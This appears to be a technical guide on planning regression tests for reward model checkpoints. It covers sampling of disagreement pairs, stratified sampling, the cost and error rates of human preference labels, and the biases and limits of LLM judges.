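√( 1 − 2δ(2s − 1) + δ² )

The score margins give a rough estimate of s. Suppose the new checkpoint scores response A 2 points above response B, while the old checkpoint scores B 0.5 points above A. The Bradley–Terry model converts these margins into probabilities of 88% and 38% that A, the new checkpoint's choice, is better. Sawade and colleagues average the two probabilities, which here gives s = 63%.

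The margins make almost no difference to the selection probabilities. With δ = 0.02, this pair's relative selection probability is 0.995, compared with 1.000 for a pair where s is 50%. Even if the margins made the outcome certain, it would be 0.98 or 1.02. The best plan for pairwise accuracy is therefore very close to a simple random sample of the disagreement pairs.

Strictly, the rule would also use about 15% of the labels on agreement pairs, because the estimator of Sawade and colleagues divides by the total weight of the sampled items and so requires agreements in the sample. The team can leave these pairs out of the sample because it can count the agreements in its pool without labelling them.

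The rule and a random sample of disagreements performed almost equally well in experiments with classifiers. In comparisons of two models, including one between two spam filters, the rule needed 70% to 90% fewer labels than ordinary random sampling to identify the better model. For models that predict numbers, versions of the rule favour items where the predictions are far apart, because the loss for those models depends on the size of the error, whereas pairwise accuracy counts every error equally.

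### Maximum discrepancy competitions

A maximum discrepancy competition always selects the cases on which two models differ most, to find strong counterexamples to each. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *I Am Going MAD*, ran one for eleven image classifiers. For each pair of classifiers, they searched a collection of 168,000 images for 30 on which both were confident but gave very different answers. Five graduate students labelled the selected images. The final ranking broadly matched the classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

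Extreme cases can all show the same kind of failure, so *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2024), which applied the method to eight language models, added a penalty for prompts similar to those already selected.

The comparison of ten reward models by Luo and colleagues (January 2026) was a competition of this kind. They collected prompts from six benchmarks covering general knowledge, maths, coding, common sense, truthfulness and instruction following. A language model rewrote the prompts to make them harder and less likely to match the reward models' training data. For each of 1,000 prompts, five language models drawn from a pool of 20 each wrote a response, giving 10,000 possible pairs.

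Each reward model's scores were rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For each of the 45 combinations of two models, the ten response pairs on which the models' score gaps differed most were selected. Claude Sonnet 4 judged these 450 pairs, and a Bradley–Terry model turned the wins into a ranking.

To check the judge, three researchers labelled 200 selected pairs. Claude agreed with their majority vote on 94.5% of them, and two other language models agreed on 92.5% and 93.0%.

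The ranking differed sharply from RewardBench 2's. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came first, agreeing with the judge on 91.6% of its pairs, and the next two models scored 74.8% and 65.3%. The RewardBench 2 leader, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, came last with 24.9%, while its predecessor, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, came sixth with 44.1%. A team that read these figures as accuracies would conclude that the update had made the model much worse.

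The figures can't be accuracies, however, because a model can only score higher here if another scores lower. The ten agreement rates average 49.9%, and they would still average about 50% if every model were 95% accurate in ordinary use.

Weighting can't turn the results into an accuracy estimate either, because the rule takes the top ten pairs and gives the others no chance of selection, as in the last row of the table of 200 labels. Wang and colleagues state that the method doesn't measure absolute performance and should complement ordinary accuracy tests.

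Testing only the most extreme disagreements can even make the less accurate checkpoint look better. Suppose the team's two checkpoints disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 pairs, and the new one is right on 600 of those, making it 2 percentage points more accurate overall. If the old checkpoint happens to be right on eight of the ten most extreme disagreements, a comparison on those ten pairs will clearly favor it.

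Luo and colleagues found that their ranking hardly changed over five runs with new prompts and responses, while rankings from random pairs varied much more. That consistency helps in finding differences, but a rule that always selects the same kind of extreme case can give consistent results without representing normal use. The selection rule also may not explain the whole change in ranking, because the prompts differed from those in RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues built from human prompts that other evaluations hadn't used.

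The selected pairs are useful for finding faults. Some reward models in the study preferred short answers even where the question called for detail. A team that finds such a pattern can draw a random sample of similar pairs to measure how often it occurs. It can also train on the selected pairs, but it should check for side effects. When Luo and colleagues trained a reward model on 4,500 such pairs, its overall RewardBench 2 score rose from 56.8% to 59.9%, but its score in the Focus domain fell by 5.4 points.

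### Fixed subsets chosen from past results

Another way to shrink a test is to keep only the questions that best predicted earlier models' scores. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, compare several ways to choose them:

- Anchor Points groups questions that the same past models got right, keeps one from each group and weights it by the size of the group.
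- tinyBenchmarks estimates how hard each question is and how able each model is, and uses these to predict the missing answers.
- metabench uses similar estimates to pick the most informative question at each level of ability.
- mRMR picks questions that are strongly related to the total score but not to each other.

All of the methods then predict a new model's full score from its answers to the subset. With results from 30 past models and 5% of the questions, mRMR combined with a flexible regression gave the smallest prediction errors. This combination performed poorly when there were very few past models, which is likely to be a problem for a team with only a handful of old checkpoints.

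These methods are also of limited use to most reward model teams. They need a fully labelled test set to start with, so they reduce computing time but not labelling work. A reward model that outputs a number needs little computing time to score a few thousand pairs. A subset makes more sense for reward models that write out long reasoning before each verdict.

For a regression test, the bigger concern is that the subset depends on the errors of old checkpoints. Suppose a set of 2,000 pairs includes 1,000 that every old checkpoint ranked correctly. Those pairs don't distinguish the old checkpoints, so mRMR has no basis for choosing them. If a new checkpoint gets 40 of them wrong, its accuracy on the full set falls by 2 points, but the subset shows no change.

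Anchor Points would put the 1,000 pairs in one group and keep one of them. There is a 96% chance that the new fault does not affect that pair. In the other 4% of cases, the estimated accuracy drops by 50 points, because the pair stands for half the test set. A random subset of 100 pairs would contain about two of the 40 new errors on average. That is too few to prove a regression, but the ordinary standard error would still correctly measure the uncertainty.

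*Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) selects prompts without using past scores, so its choice doesn't depend on which questions old models failed. It also points out that in any small subset, overestimates in one capability can cancel out underestimates in another, so the overall score looks right even though every part of it is wrong. A team using a subset should therefore compare the subset's results with the full set's in each domain. Users also rarely know in advance how large the subset has to be. *BayesAME* (2026) addresses this problem, but it still relies on full results from earlier models.

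### Random and stratified sampling

In stratified sampling, the team divides the pool into groups, draws a random sample from each and weights each group's result by its share of the pool. The estimate is unbiased whatever the groups are. It is more precise than an estimate from a simple random sample if the model's accuracy differs between groups, because chance no longer determines each group's share of the sample.

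In the example pool, drawing exactly 150 clear pairs and 50 close ones would save 19% of the labels that a random sample needs for the same precision. The best split follows Neyman's rule, under which the number of labels in each group is proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its results. That split is 129 clear pairs and 71 close ones, and it would save 23%.

In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked a smaller model each question ten times and sorted the questions into five groups by how much the meaning of its answers varied. They then used the smaller model's consistency to approximate Neyman's rule for how many questions to label from each group. This reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 28% on four benchmarks, averaging 22.9%. Active testing with inverse-probability weights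 did no better than random sampling on any of the four, because the weights magnified every mismatch between the smaller model and the model being tested.

The possible improvement was small. In one experiment, allocating labels in proportion to group size reduced the squared error by about 9%, the approximate rule by 16% and a perfect version of Neyman's rule by 17%.

When the team has more disagreement pairs than it can label, it can stratify them by score margin. Suppose the new checkpoint is right on 80% of the half where the margins favour it most and on 40% of the other half. Sampling equally from the two halves would save about 17% of the labels. If the margins are uninformative, sampling this way requires practically no extra labels.

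Stratification is more valuable when the team needs a result for a small but important group. If safety prompts make up 5% of the pool, a random sample of 200 pairs will contain about ten. The team could instead label 100 safety pairs and 100 others, then weight the safety results at 5% of the overall score. The overall estimate becomes less precise, but the safety estimate uses ten times as many labels.

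Simple random sampling is the better choice when the team can't reliably predict the model's errors, when many labels are likely to be wrong, or when it plans to reuse the labels for purposes it can't foresee. A selection tuned to one checkpoint may be inefficient for the next. If the team uses unequal probabilities, it should store each pair's selection probability with its label, because nobody can correct for the selection later without it.

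## What do human labels cost, and how do their errors affect the test?

The running example's 195 labels are enough only if every label is right. People make mistakes and often disagree about which response is better, so the team will need more labels.

### Prices and times per label

The cost of a label is mainly the labeller's time multiplied by their hourly pay, and the time varies widely. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people took about 10 seconds per judgment. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators took an average of 419 seconds, or about seven minutes, to compare two long responses, and they also had to read a deliberately difficult question.

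Hourly pay varies less. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) paid people $14 an hour through Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) paid about $18 an hour through the same site. At those rates, a seven-minute comparison costs about $1.63 to $2.10.

Published prices for preference labels are scarce, so the table adds three simpler labeling tasks. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) had people label TikTok comments for hate speech. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) bought three labels for each of 400 examples on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), the task was to decide whether "they" was singular or plural.

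| Task | Date | Cost per label |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling a short comment | April 2026 | $0.08 |
| Labelling an example on Mechanical Turk | October 2024 | $0.48 |
| Interpreting "they" | November 2026 | $0.41, or $0.93 per usable label |
| Comparing two responses to one's own question | October 2026 | about $0.74 per usable label |
| Comparing two long responses | December 2025 | $1.63 to $2.10 (419 seconds at $14 to $18 an hour) |

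Discarding unreliable workers' labels can double the price of each usable label. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* paid every crowd worker but kept only the reliable ones' answers. Local students cost $0.69 per label, more than the crowd's nominal price but less than its price per usable label.

At seven minutes each, 195 labels take about 23 hours and cost $320 to $410. Labelling all 1,960 pairs would take 228 hours and cost $3,200 to $4,100. Labelling platforms may add a fee. In 2024, AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, charged $0.21 per completed task for human evaluations on its Bedrock service, even when customers supplied their own labellers.

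Specialists cost more. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) required annotators to have relevant degrees for science questions and software engineering experience for code. At an assumed wage of $60 an hour, a seven-minute label would cost $7 and the 195 labels about $1,360.

### How often annotators agree

Researchers usually report agreement as kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Weighted kappa penalises large differences in rating more than small ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied two datasets with several labels per pair in *Diverging Preferences* (2024). The second, HelpSteer2, has separate helpfulness ratings for each response, which they converted into preferences. They counted a pair as disputed if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. *Can the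 Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) covers conversations about dementia care.

| Data | Annotators per pair | Agreement | Disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 4 | weighted kappa 0.27 | 39% |
| HelpSteer2 | 3 to 5 | weighted kappa 0.39 | 24% |
| CH-Wang and colleagues, 100 items | 4 | kappa 0.47 | not given |
| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, 400 pairs | 3 | kappa 0.52 | not given |

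Some published agreement figures are much higher because the researchers removed disagreements first. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 after keeping the three most similar labels for each pair and dropping pairs where even those three differed widely. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports 0.84 with the same filtering and 0.88 after also dropping ties. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.71 after similar filtering and extra quality checks.

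Part of this increase in agreement comes from the filtering itself. Among five coin tosses, at least three always match, so keeping the three most similar labels can produce perfect agreement from random answers. A team that wants to know how often a single label is wrong needs the agreement rate from before filtering.

### Mistakes and differences of taste

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three causes of variation in human ratings. People interpret a task differently, they make careless errors, and they sometimes have to pick one answer when several seem reasonable.

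Taste and interpretation seem to cause most disputes between annotators. When Zhang and colleagues read samples of disputed pairs, they found that the preferred level of detail played a part in 38% of MultiPref disputes and 44% of HelpSteer2 disputes. Unclear prompts contributed to 20% and 22%. Factual errors or broken output in the responses, which some annotators may have missed, contributed to 14% and 24%. (One dispute can have several causes.)

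People also contradict their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their first answers. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

Whether a minority vote is an error depends on what the reward model should predict. Suppose 60% of users prefer response A and 40% prefer B. If the target is the majority's preference, a vote for B is a wrong label, even though the voter made no mistake. The calculations below treat these differences of taste and labellers' mistakes alike, but clearer instructions and better labeller training reduce only the mistakes.

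### The effect of random errors

Let η be the share of labels on disagreement pairs that are wrong, and assume that errors are equally likely whichever checkpoint is right. The new checkpoint is truly right on a share q of these pairs. The labels favour it when it is right and the label is correct, or when it is wrong and so is the label:

q′ = q(1 − η) + (1 − q)η

Subtracting the share that favours the old checkpoint gives 2q′ − 1 = (1 − 2η)(2q − 1). Since δ = d(2q − 1), the measured difference is

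δ′ = (1 − 2η)δ

The number of labels needed is proportional to 1/δ², so label errors multiply it by 1/(1 − 2η)². For the team's 2-point change at 10% disagreement:

| Label error rate η | Measured difference | Pairs scored | Pairs labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 points | 1,960 | 195 |
| 5% | 1.8 points | 2,420 | 240 |
| 10% | 1.6 points | 3,060 | 305 |
| 20% | 1.2 points | 5,440 | 540 |
| 30% | 0.8 points | 12,250 | 1,220 |

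If the team planned for 195 labels and 20% of them were wrong, its power would be 39% instead of 80%. Random errors make a real regression look smaller than it is, but they don't cause extra false alarms, because a true difference of zero stays zero. Dividing the measured difference by 1 − 2η, where η is the fraction of labels that are wrong, corrects its size but enlarges the standard error by the same factor, so the test gains no power.

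The team can estimate the label error rate η by collecting two independent labels for some disagreement pairs. Two labels match if both are right or both are wrong, which happens at a rate a = (1 − η)² + η². Rearranging gives (1 − 2η)² = 2a − 1, so label errors multiply the number of labels needed by 1/(2a − 1). The 68% repeat rate implies an η of 20% and a factor of 2.8.

That estimate is rough because it rests on only 75 repeated judgments. The 95% interval for the repeat rate is 57% to 78%, which corresponds to factors from about 7 down to 1.8. The calculation also understates the average error rate if some pairs are much harder to judge than others. If the target is the majority's preference, the two labels should come from different people, because repeated labels from one person don't capture differences in taste between people.

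### Three labels per pair or more pairs

Many datasets use several labels per pair and take a majority vote. With independent 20% errors, the majority of three is wrong when two or three labels are wrong:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

With a majority vote, the lower error rate reduces the number of disagreement pairs needed from about 540 to 310. But each pair needs three labels instead of one, so the total is about 930 labels, 1.7 times as many for the same power.

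Labelling each pair once is more efficient than taking the majority of three labels at every error rate η below 50%. The majority vote enlarges the measured difference by a factor of 1 + 2η(1 − η), which never exceeds 1.5. That factor would have to be at least √3, or about 1.73, to make up for having a third as many pairs. Buying a third label only when the first two conflict reduces the average to 2.3 labels per pair at 20% error, but it still takes about a third more labels in total than labelling each pair once to reach the same statistical power.

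Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove that one label per item is best for identifying the more accurate of two binary classifiers when the label budget is large enough. They conjecture that the same holds for small budgets, and found no exception in a numerical search of more than four billion settings. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) also found in simulations that more items with fewer ratings each worked better for a metric that counts wins, but that more ratings per item worked better for metrics based on the size of the errors.

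Repeated labels become worthwhile when pairs are scarce or expensive. Suppose the team can get only 1,960 pairs. With 20% label error, three labels on each of the roughly 196 disagreement pairs would raise power from 39% to 60%.

If the supply of pairs is unlimited, the choice between one label per pair and a majority of three depends on what pairs cost. At 20% label error, a majority of three is cheaper overall if finding a disagreement pair costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a label. At 10% disagreement, the team has to score ten pairs on average to find one, so the threshold per scored pair is about 17% of a label's price, or about 34 cents if a label costs $2. Scoring logged responses should cost far less than that, but generating long new ones might not.

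Several labels per pair also make sense for a lasting reference set, which the team might use to measure absolute accuracy or check other labellers. If 20% of all labels were wrong at random, a checkpoint with 80% true accuracy would score 68%, and labelling more pairs would make that score more precise without correcting it. Dorner and Hardt also recommend collecting several labels per pair on a small initial sample to find unclear instructions and unsuitable labellers.

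These calculations assume independent errors, but one labeller may make the same kind of error on many pairs. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), accounting for each rater's behaviour across items increased the budget needed for a significant result. The team should spread its disagreement pairs over many labellers so that no one labeller's habits dominate the results.

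### Close calls

Label errors are probably more common on disagreement pairs than on the pool as a whole. When two responses are nearly equal in quality, a small change in scores can reverse a checkpoint's ranking, and people also find it harder to choose. The retest found more reversed labels where the first preference was slight. In the dementia-care data, kappa was 0.52 overall and 0.78 on comparisons between a trained model and a clearly weaker one.

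If the disagreement pairs all had the 59% repeat rate of the "slightly better" pairs in the retest, η would be about 29% and the team would need roughly 1,130 labels. At the 74% repeat rate for strong preferences, η would be 15% and the team would need about 410. An error rate measured on a random sample of the pool could therefore lead the team to label too few pairs.

Response times may help the team find close calls. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses slow answers and low agreement between annotators as signs of a weak preference. Both signals are noisy, and some people are slower than others, so the method compares response times only within groups of comparable answers, such as those from one person.

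Checkpoints can also disagree strongly about pairs that divide people. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models often strongly favour one response when annotators are split, so a large score gap doesn't guarantee a reliable label. On pairs that most annotators called a tie, one public reward model gave its preferred response an average probability of 76%, compared with 84% on pairs where the annotators agreed.

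### Errors that favour one checkpoint

More labels can't correct errors that consistently favour one checkpoint. In the team's table, only the new checkpoint is right on 60 pairs and only the old one is right on 40. Suppose the old checkpoint overrates long responses and the labellers do too, so they mislabel 30% of the 60 pairs but only 5% of the 40. On average, the new checkpoint then agrees with the labels on 60 × 0.70 + 40 × 0.05 = 44 of these pairs and the old one on 56. The team would measure an average loss of 1.2 points instead of the true gain of 2, and a larger sample would make them more confident in the wrong result.

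Dorner and Hardt's theorem does not cover cases like this. A majority vote can help if each labeller is right more often than wrong on every pair and their errors are independent. In the example, three labels per pair would shrink the apparent loss to about 0.5 points. Five would make the two checkpoints look almost equal, so the test would still miss nearly all of the true 2-point gain. But if most labellers make the same error on a pair, the majority label will be wrong too.

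The same problem can arise when a checkpoint was trained on labels from the test set's labellers. It may reproduce their errors, which the test will then count as correct. To check for such bias, the team can have more careful labellers relabel a random sample of the disagreement pairs. If the corrections mostly favour one checkpoint, the errors aren't random. The team can also compare how often the original labels and the new ones favour the longer response.

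### Ties and disputed pairs

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 148 of 821 judgments, or 18%, were ties. If the labelling form has no tie option, people who see no difference have to guess, and their guesses add noise. If 20% of disagreement pairs were ties, leaving out the option would raise the number of labels needed for the same power from 244 to about 305.

Wang and colleagues' form lets people choose how strongly they prefer a response, but it has no option for a tie. A pair becomes a tie when its retained labels average to zero, for example because some people slightly prefer one response and others slightly prefer the other. A tie can therefore hide real disagreement. Wang and colleagues keep tied pairs in the published data but leave them out of reward model training.

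Removing disputed pairs makes a test set cleaner but changes what it measures. The result then applies only to pairs on which people agree, so the test can miss a regression on matters of taste. The filter also removes many close calls, where the checkpoints are most likely to differ. It is better to keep every vote and report disputed pairs separately.

### The choice-blindness experiment

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when their stated preference is swapped. Fifty people each chose the better response in 20 pairs. For four of those pairs, the next page showed only the response they had rejected, labelled as their choice, and they were asked to justify it.

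Participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants noticed none. In 21% of cases, participants based their justification on the swapped response. In another 34.5%, they based it on the response they had actually chosen, which suggests that some people remembered their choice without noticing the swap. Most of the other justifications were too vague to match to either response.

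People missed 91% of the swaps, which shows that a written justification is a weak check against recording errors. The 91% is not a label error rate, because the experimenter made the swaps after people had chosen. The experiment may exaggerate the problem, since participants could no longer see both responses, whereas labellers on professional platforms often can.

Wu then swapped a random share of the training labels in a public dataset of 160,800 pairs, trained reward models on it, and tested them on 8,552 pairs with unaltered labels. The table shows results for the smaller of two model types, which has 86 million parameters.

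| Training labels swapped | Fall in accuracy | Rankings that differ from the clean model's |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 20% | 2.5 points | not given |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

Accuracy falls slowly at first because the better response still wins more often than it loses in the training data, though random swaps make it win less often. The model can therefore still learn the right order, but with a smaller score gap. Swapping about 16% of labels halved the average gap in the smaller model, while halving it in the larger, 2-billion-parameter model took about 33%.

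Wu concludes that ordinary accuracy figures conceal this damage, but a paired test can reveal much of it. McNemar's test detected the 10% swaps in 64% of comparisons and the higher rates every time. With the planned 1,960 pairs, the team would detect a 0.9-point fall only about 22% of the time, but would almost always detect the 4.5-point fall. Both figures depend on a clean comparison checkpoint and accurate test labels. If the old and new checkpoints learned from equally corrupted data, the test might show no difference.

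Wu also swapped labels only on selected pairs. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps changed 40% of the smaller model's rankings, almost as many as swapping half of all labels at random did. Swapping them on the 30% with the largest gaps changed 23%.

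## When can an LLM's labels replace human labels?

Human labels for all 1,960 pairs would cost the team more than $3,000. An LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to say which of two responses is better, could label them for under $20. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges with list prices between $0.15 and $5 per million tokens of input, so a pair of 2,000 tokens costs a cent at most. (Judges that reason at length cost more, because providers also charge for output.)

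At these prices, the team can offset random errors by labelling more pairs. If a judge is wrong on 30% of disagreement pairs, regardless of which checkpoint is right, the team needs about 1,220 labels instead of 195, and the extra labels cost about $10. However, more labels don't correct errors that favour one checkpoint, and a single judge has the same biases on every pair.

### Equal accuracy on both sides

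As before, q is the share of disagreement pairs on which the new checkpoint is right. Let s_new be the judge's accuracy on the pairs where the new checkpoint is right, and s_old its accuracy on the pairs where the old one is right. The judge picks the new checkpoint's choice when the new one is right and the judge is too, or when the old one is right and the judge is wrong:

q_LLM = q × s_new + (1 − q)(1 − s_old)

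Since δ = d(2q − 1), the accuracy difference measured with the judge's labels is

δ_LLM = (s_new + s_old − 1)δ + d(s_new − s_old)

The first term is the true difference, shrunk by the judge's errors just as random human errors shrink it. The second term is a bias that remains even when the checkpoints are equally good, and it disappears only if s_new equals s_old. So for a trustworthy comparison, the judge must be right more often than wrong on disagreement pairs, and about equally accurate whichever checkpoint is right.

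Suppose the new checkpoint is slightly worse and is right on only 45% of disagreement pairs. The judge recognises 80% of its correct choices but only 60% of the old checkpoint's. For 100 disagreement pairs:

| | Judge picks new checkpoint's choice | Judge picks old checkpoint's choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New checkpoint right** | 36 | 9 | 45 |
| **Old checkpoint right** | 22 | 33 | 55 |
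| **Total** | 58 | 42 | 100 |

The judge favours the new checkpoint on 58% of the pairs where the two checkpoints disagree. If those pairs make up 10% of the test set, a true loss of 1 point looks like a gain of 1.6 points. The judge's overall accuracy of 69% doesn't reveal the problem, because a judge that was 69% accurate whichever checkpoint was right would have shown a small loss.

Unequal accuracy also produces false alarms. The table assumes two equally good checkpoints, 10% disagreement and the planned 1,960 pairs.

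| Gap between s_new and s_old | Apparent change | Chance that the test reports a change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 5% |
| 5 points | 0.5 points | 11% |
| 10 points | 1.0 point | 29% |
| 20 points | 2.0 points | 80% |

If cheap labels allow a test set with ten times as many pairs, a 5-point gap would cause a false alarm 60% of the time instead of 11%.

### Sources of unequal accuracy

The most likely cause is that the new checkpoint trained on the same LLM's labels and learned some of its errors, as can happen with human labellers. This could produce the reversal above. Suppose the judge is normally 80% accurate, but on 14 of the 55 pairs where the old checkpoint is right, the new one repeats an error it learned from the judge. The judge gets all 14 wrong, plus about 8 of the other 41, so it is right on 33 of 55, or 60%. A team that trained on GPT-4's preferences should therefore not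 run its regression test on RMB, whose labels also come from GPT-4.

A judge from the same model family as the model it grades may cause a similar problem. *ProactBench* (2026) tests whether language models go beyond what the user asked for. On one part of it, GPT-5.5 led the second-best model by 25.5 points when GPT-5.4 was the judge, by 8.2 points under Claude Opus 4.7 and by 5.0 under Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.5 came first under all three judges, but a change of judge might have reversed a lead of 2 points.

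The judge and a checkpoint can also favor the same feature of the responses without any common training. Length used to be the standard example, but it seems to matter less for current judges. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between their judges' verdicts and differences in length (below 0.011 for all 21), though they used a single set of instructions. Other features still matter. In *DSArena* (2026), people uploaded their own data, compared reports from two AI agents and voted for one. On 500 of these comparisons, people chose the report with more figures 69.7% of the time, compared with 56.7% for three LLM judges on average. The judges put more weight on statistical method. In 37 cases where the judges agreed that one report had the better figures and the other was more correct, they chose the more correct one 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 41% for people.

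If a new checkpoint has learned that users like figures and the old one hasn't, these judges will count some of the new checkpoint's correct predictions as errors. The judges' standard is arguably better, but a team that uses it should describe the result as a test of statistical rigour, not of user preference.

Bias from the order of the responses is easier to deal with, because it only adds noise if the order is random. Norman and colleagues found that judges' rates of choosing the first response departed from 50% by between 0.2 points (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 19 points (Qwen 3 8B). If the team always showed the new checkpoint's choice first, a 19-point bias would create an apparent change of nearly 4 points between equally good checkpoints.

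### Rankings that a weaker judge reverses

A judge can also fail when it is worse than the models it evaluates. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge can completely reverse the ranking of models that are better than it. Their result covers tasks with two possible answers, including ranking a preference pair.

An LLM judge that labels 80% of pairs correctly can rank two reward models in the wrong order. Suppose both models are right on all of those pairs and on some of the others, for accuracies of 85% and 90%. The models then differ only on pairs that the judge labels incorrectly, where a model matches the judge's label only by making the same mistake. The weaker model does so on 15% of all pairs and the stronger one on 10%, so the weaker model scores 80 + 15 = 95% against the judge's labels and the stronger one scores 80 +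 10 = 90%.

Real models are not nested so neatly, but Dorner and colleagues found similar effects on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They used answers from GPT-4, which gets 84% of the questions right, to score Claude Sonnet and a series of invented models, which they made by correcting more and more of Claude's wrong answers. The resulting ranking was badly wrong. In a more realistic test, they used answers from Llama-3-70B, which is 79% accurate, to score the ten leading models of July 2024. The ranking changed a great deal, though it was not fully reversed.

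Reward models may well be in this position because, unlike a general-purpose judge, they learn from large numbers of human preferences. In *LLMAdBench*, an 8-billion-parameter judge trained on human preferences predicted people's choices better than a majority vote of eight judges without that training. Adding judges to a panel doesn't help much if they make the same mistakes.

Dorner and colleagues also show that a judge with a high agreement rate can still rank models incorrectly. If its verdicts match the truth at a rate r, its estimate of a model's accuracy can be off by up to 1 − r in either direction. The errors for two models can go in opposite directions, so the judge is only guaranteed to rank them correctly if their accuracies differ by more than 2(1 − r). For a 2-point difference, r would have to exceed 99%.

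The team can do somewhat better because it knows which pairs the two reward models disagree on. Each wrong label on one of these pairs moves the measured difference by two pairs. If the models disagree on a fraction d of all pairs, a judge with error rate e on those pairs can shift the result by at most 2de. With 10% disagreement, a 2-point change keeps its sign even in the worst case if the judge is more than 90% accurate on the disagreement pairs. At 68% accuracy, the result could shift by up to 6.4 points.

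These are worst cases, but a real example comes close. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two LLM judges mark answers to the biology questions in MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judges' marks put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, with 95% intervals well away from zero. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from Gemma 3. One of the judges was Gemma 4 31B, from the same family as the model it underrated, so a judge doesn't always favour models from its own family.

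### Current agreement between judges and people

The largest recent comparison, in Xu and Sun's *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), started with about 55,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena. Removing ties left 39,716 pairs. GPT-5.2, asked to pick the better response in each pair, agreed with the human vote 68.3% of the time. Newer models did no better on *DSArena*'s data analyses. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) breaks agreement down by type of question. Norman and colleagues' judges labelled three public test sets: RewardBench; MT-Bench, where experts compared chatbot responses; and JudgeBench, where one response is objectively correct.

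| Task | Source of the reference label | Judges | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | one user's vote | GPT-5.2 | 68% |
| Data analysis (*DSArena*) | one user's vote | GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5, MiMo V2.6 Pro | 66% to 67% |
| Legal philosophy, most agreed questions | individual annotators | several LLMs, averaged | 75% to 79% |
| Legal philosophy, two least agreed questions | individual annotators | several LLMs, averaged | 48% and 54% |
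| MT-Bench | expert preference | 21 judges | 79% to 85% |
| RewardBench | chosen and rejected responses | 21 judges | 83% to 96% |
| JudgeBench | objective correctness | 21 judges | 65% to 96% |

Newer LLMs are much better than older ones at judging correctness but hardly any better at predicting human preferences. GPT-4o, from May 2024, scored 66.7% on JudgeBench, which tests correctness, and 83.2% on MT-Bench, which tests agreement with human preferences. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, scored 96.4% on JudgeBench and 84.9% on MT-Bench.

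Part of the reason is that people disagree with each other. Human annotators matched one another only 51% and 53% of the time on the two legal questions where they agreed least, about as often as the LLMs matched them. When three people split two to one, even a judge that always sides with the majority matches only two of them. GPT-5.2's 68% agreement with single votes therefore doesn't mean that it is wrong about the majority's preference on 32% of pairs, but it also doesn't show that the judge is as good as a person.

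*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examines whether LLM judges can replace human raters on three software tasks, such as rating how well a message describes a code change. Researchers usually compare a judge with the median of several people's ratings, which is an easier target than one person's noisy rating. The paper scores people the same way, comparing each person with the median of the others. By this measure, the best judges from the original studies fell below the human baseline overall, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 brought no consistent improvement. Some judges had seemed to beat people on items where raters disagreed, but a human rater put in the judge's place could show the same apparent advantage, so it came at least partly from how the items were selected.

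A judge can also agree with people often and still be a poor substitute for human labels. GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 72% of the Chatbot Arena pairs that included an older model, GPT-4-1106-Preview. But GPT-4-1106-Preview won 76% of those comparisons, so always picking it would have agreed with people more often. Xu and Sun found a correlation of only 0.18 between GPT-5.2's verdicts and the human votes on these pairs.

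Picking the judge that agrees most with human labels is risky too, at least when several answers are reasonable. In an experiment on rating toxic comments, Guerdan and colleagues found that the judge chosen this way performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for multiple reasonable ratings.

### Answers that a program can check

For code with unit tests or maths with a known answer, a program can label the responses, so the team doesn't need a judge. The program's labels don't depend on style or on who trained the reward model. They can still be wrong, for example if the tests miss a bug, but there is no obvious reason why such errors would favour one checkpoint.

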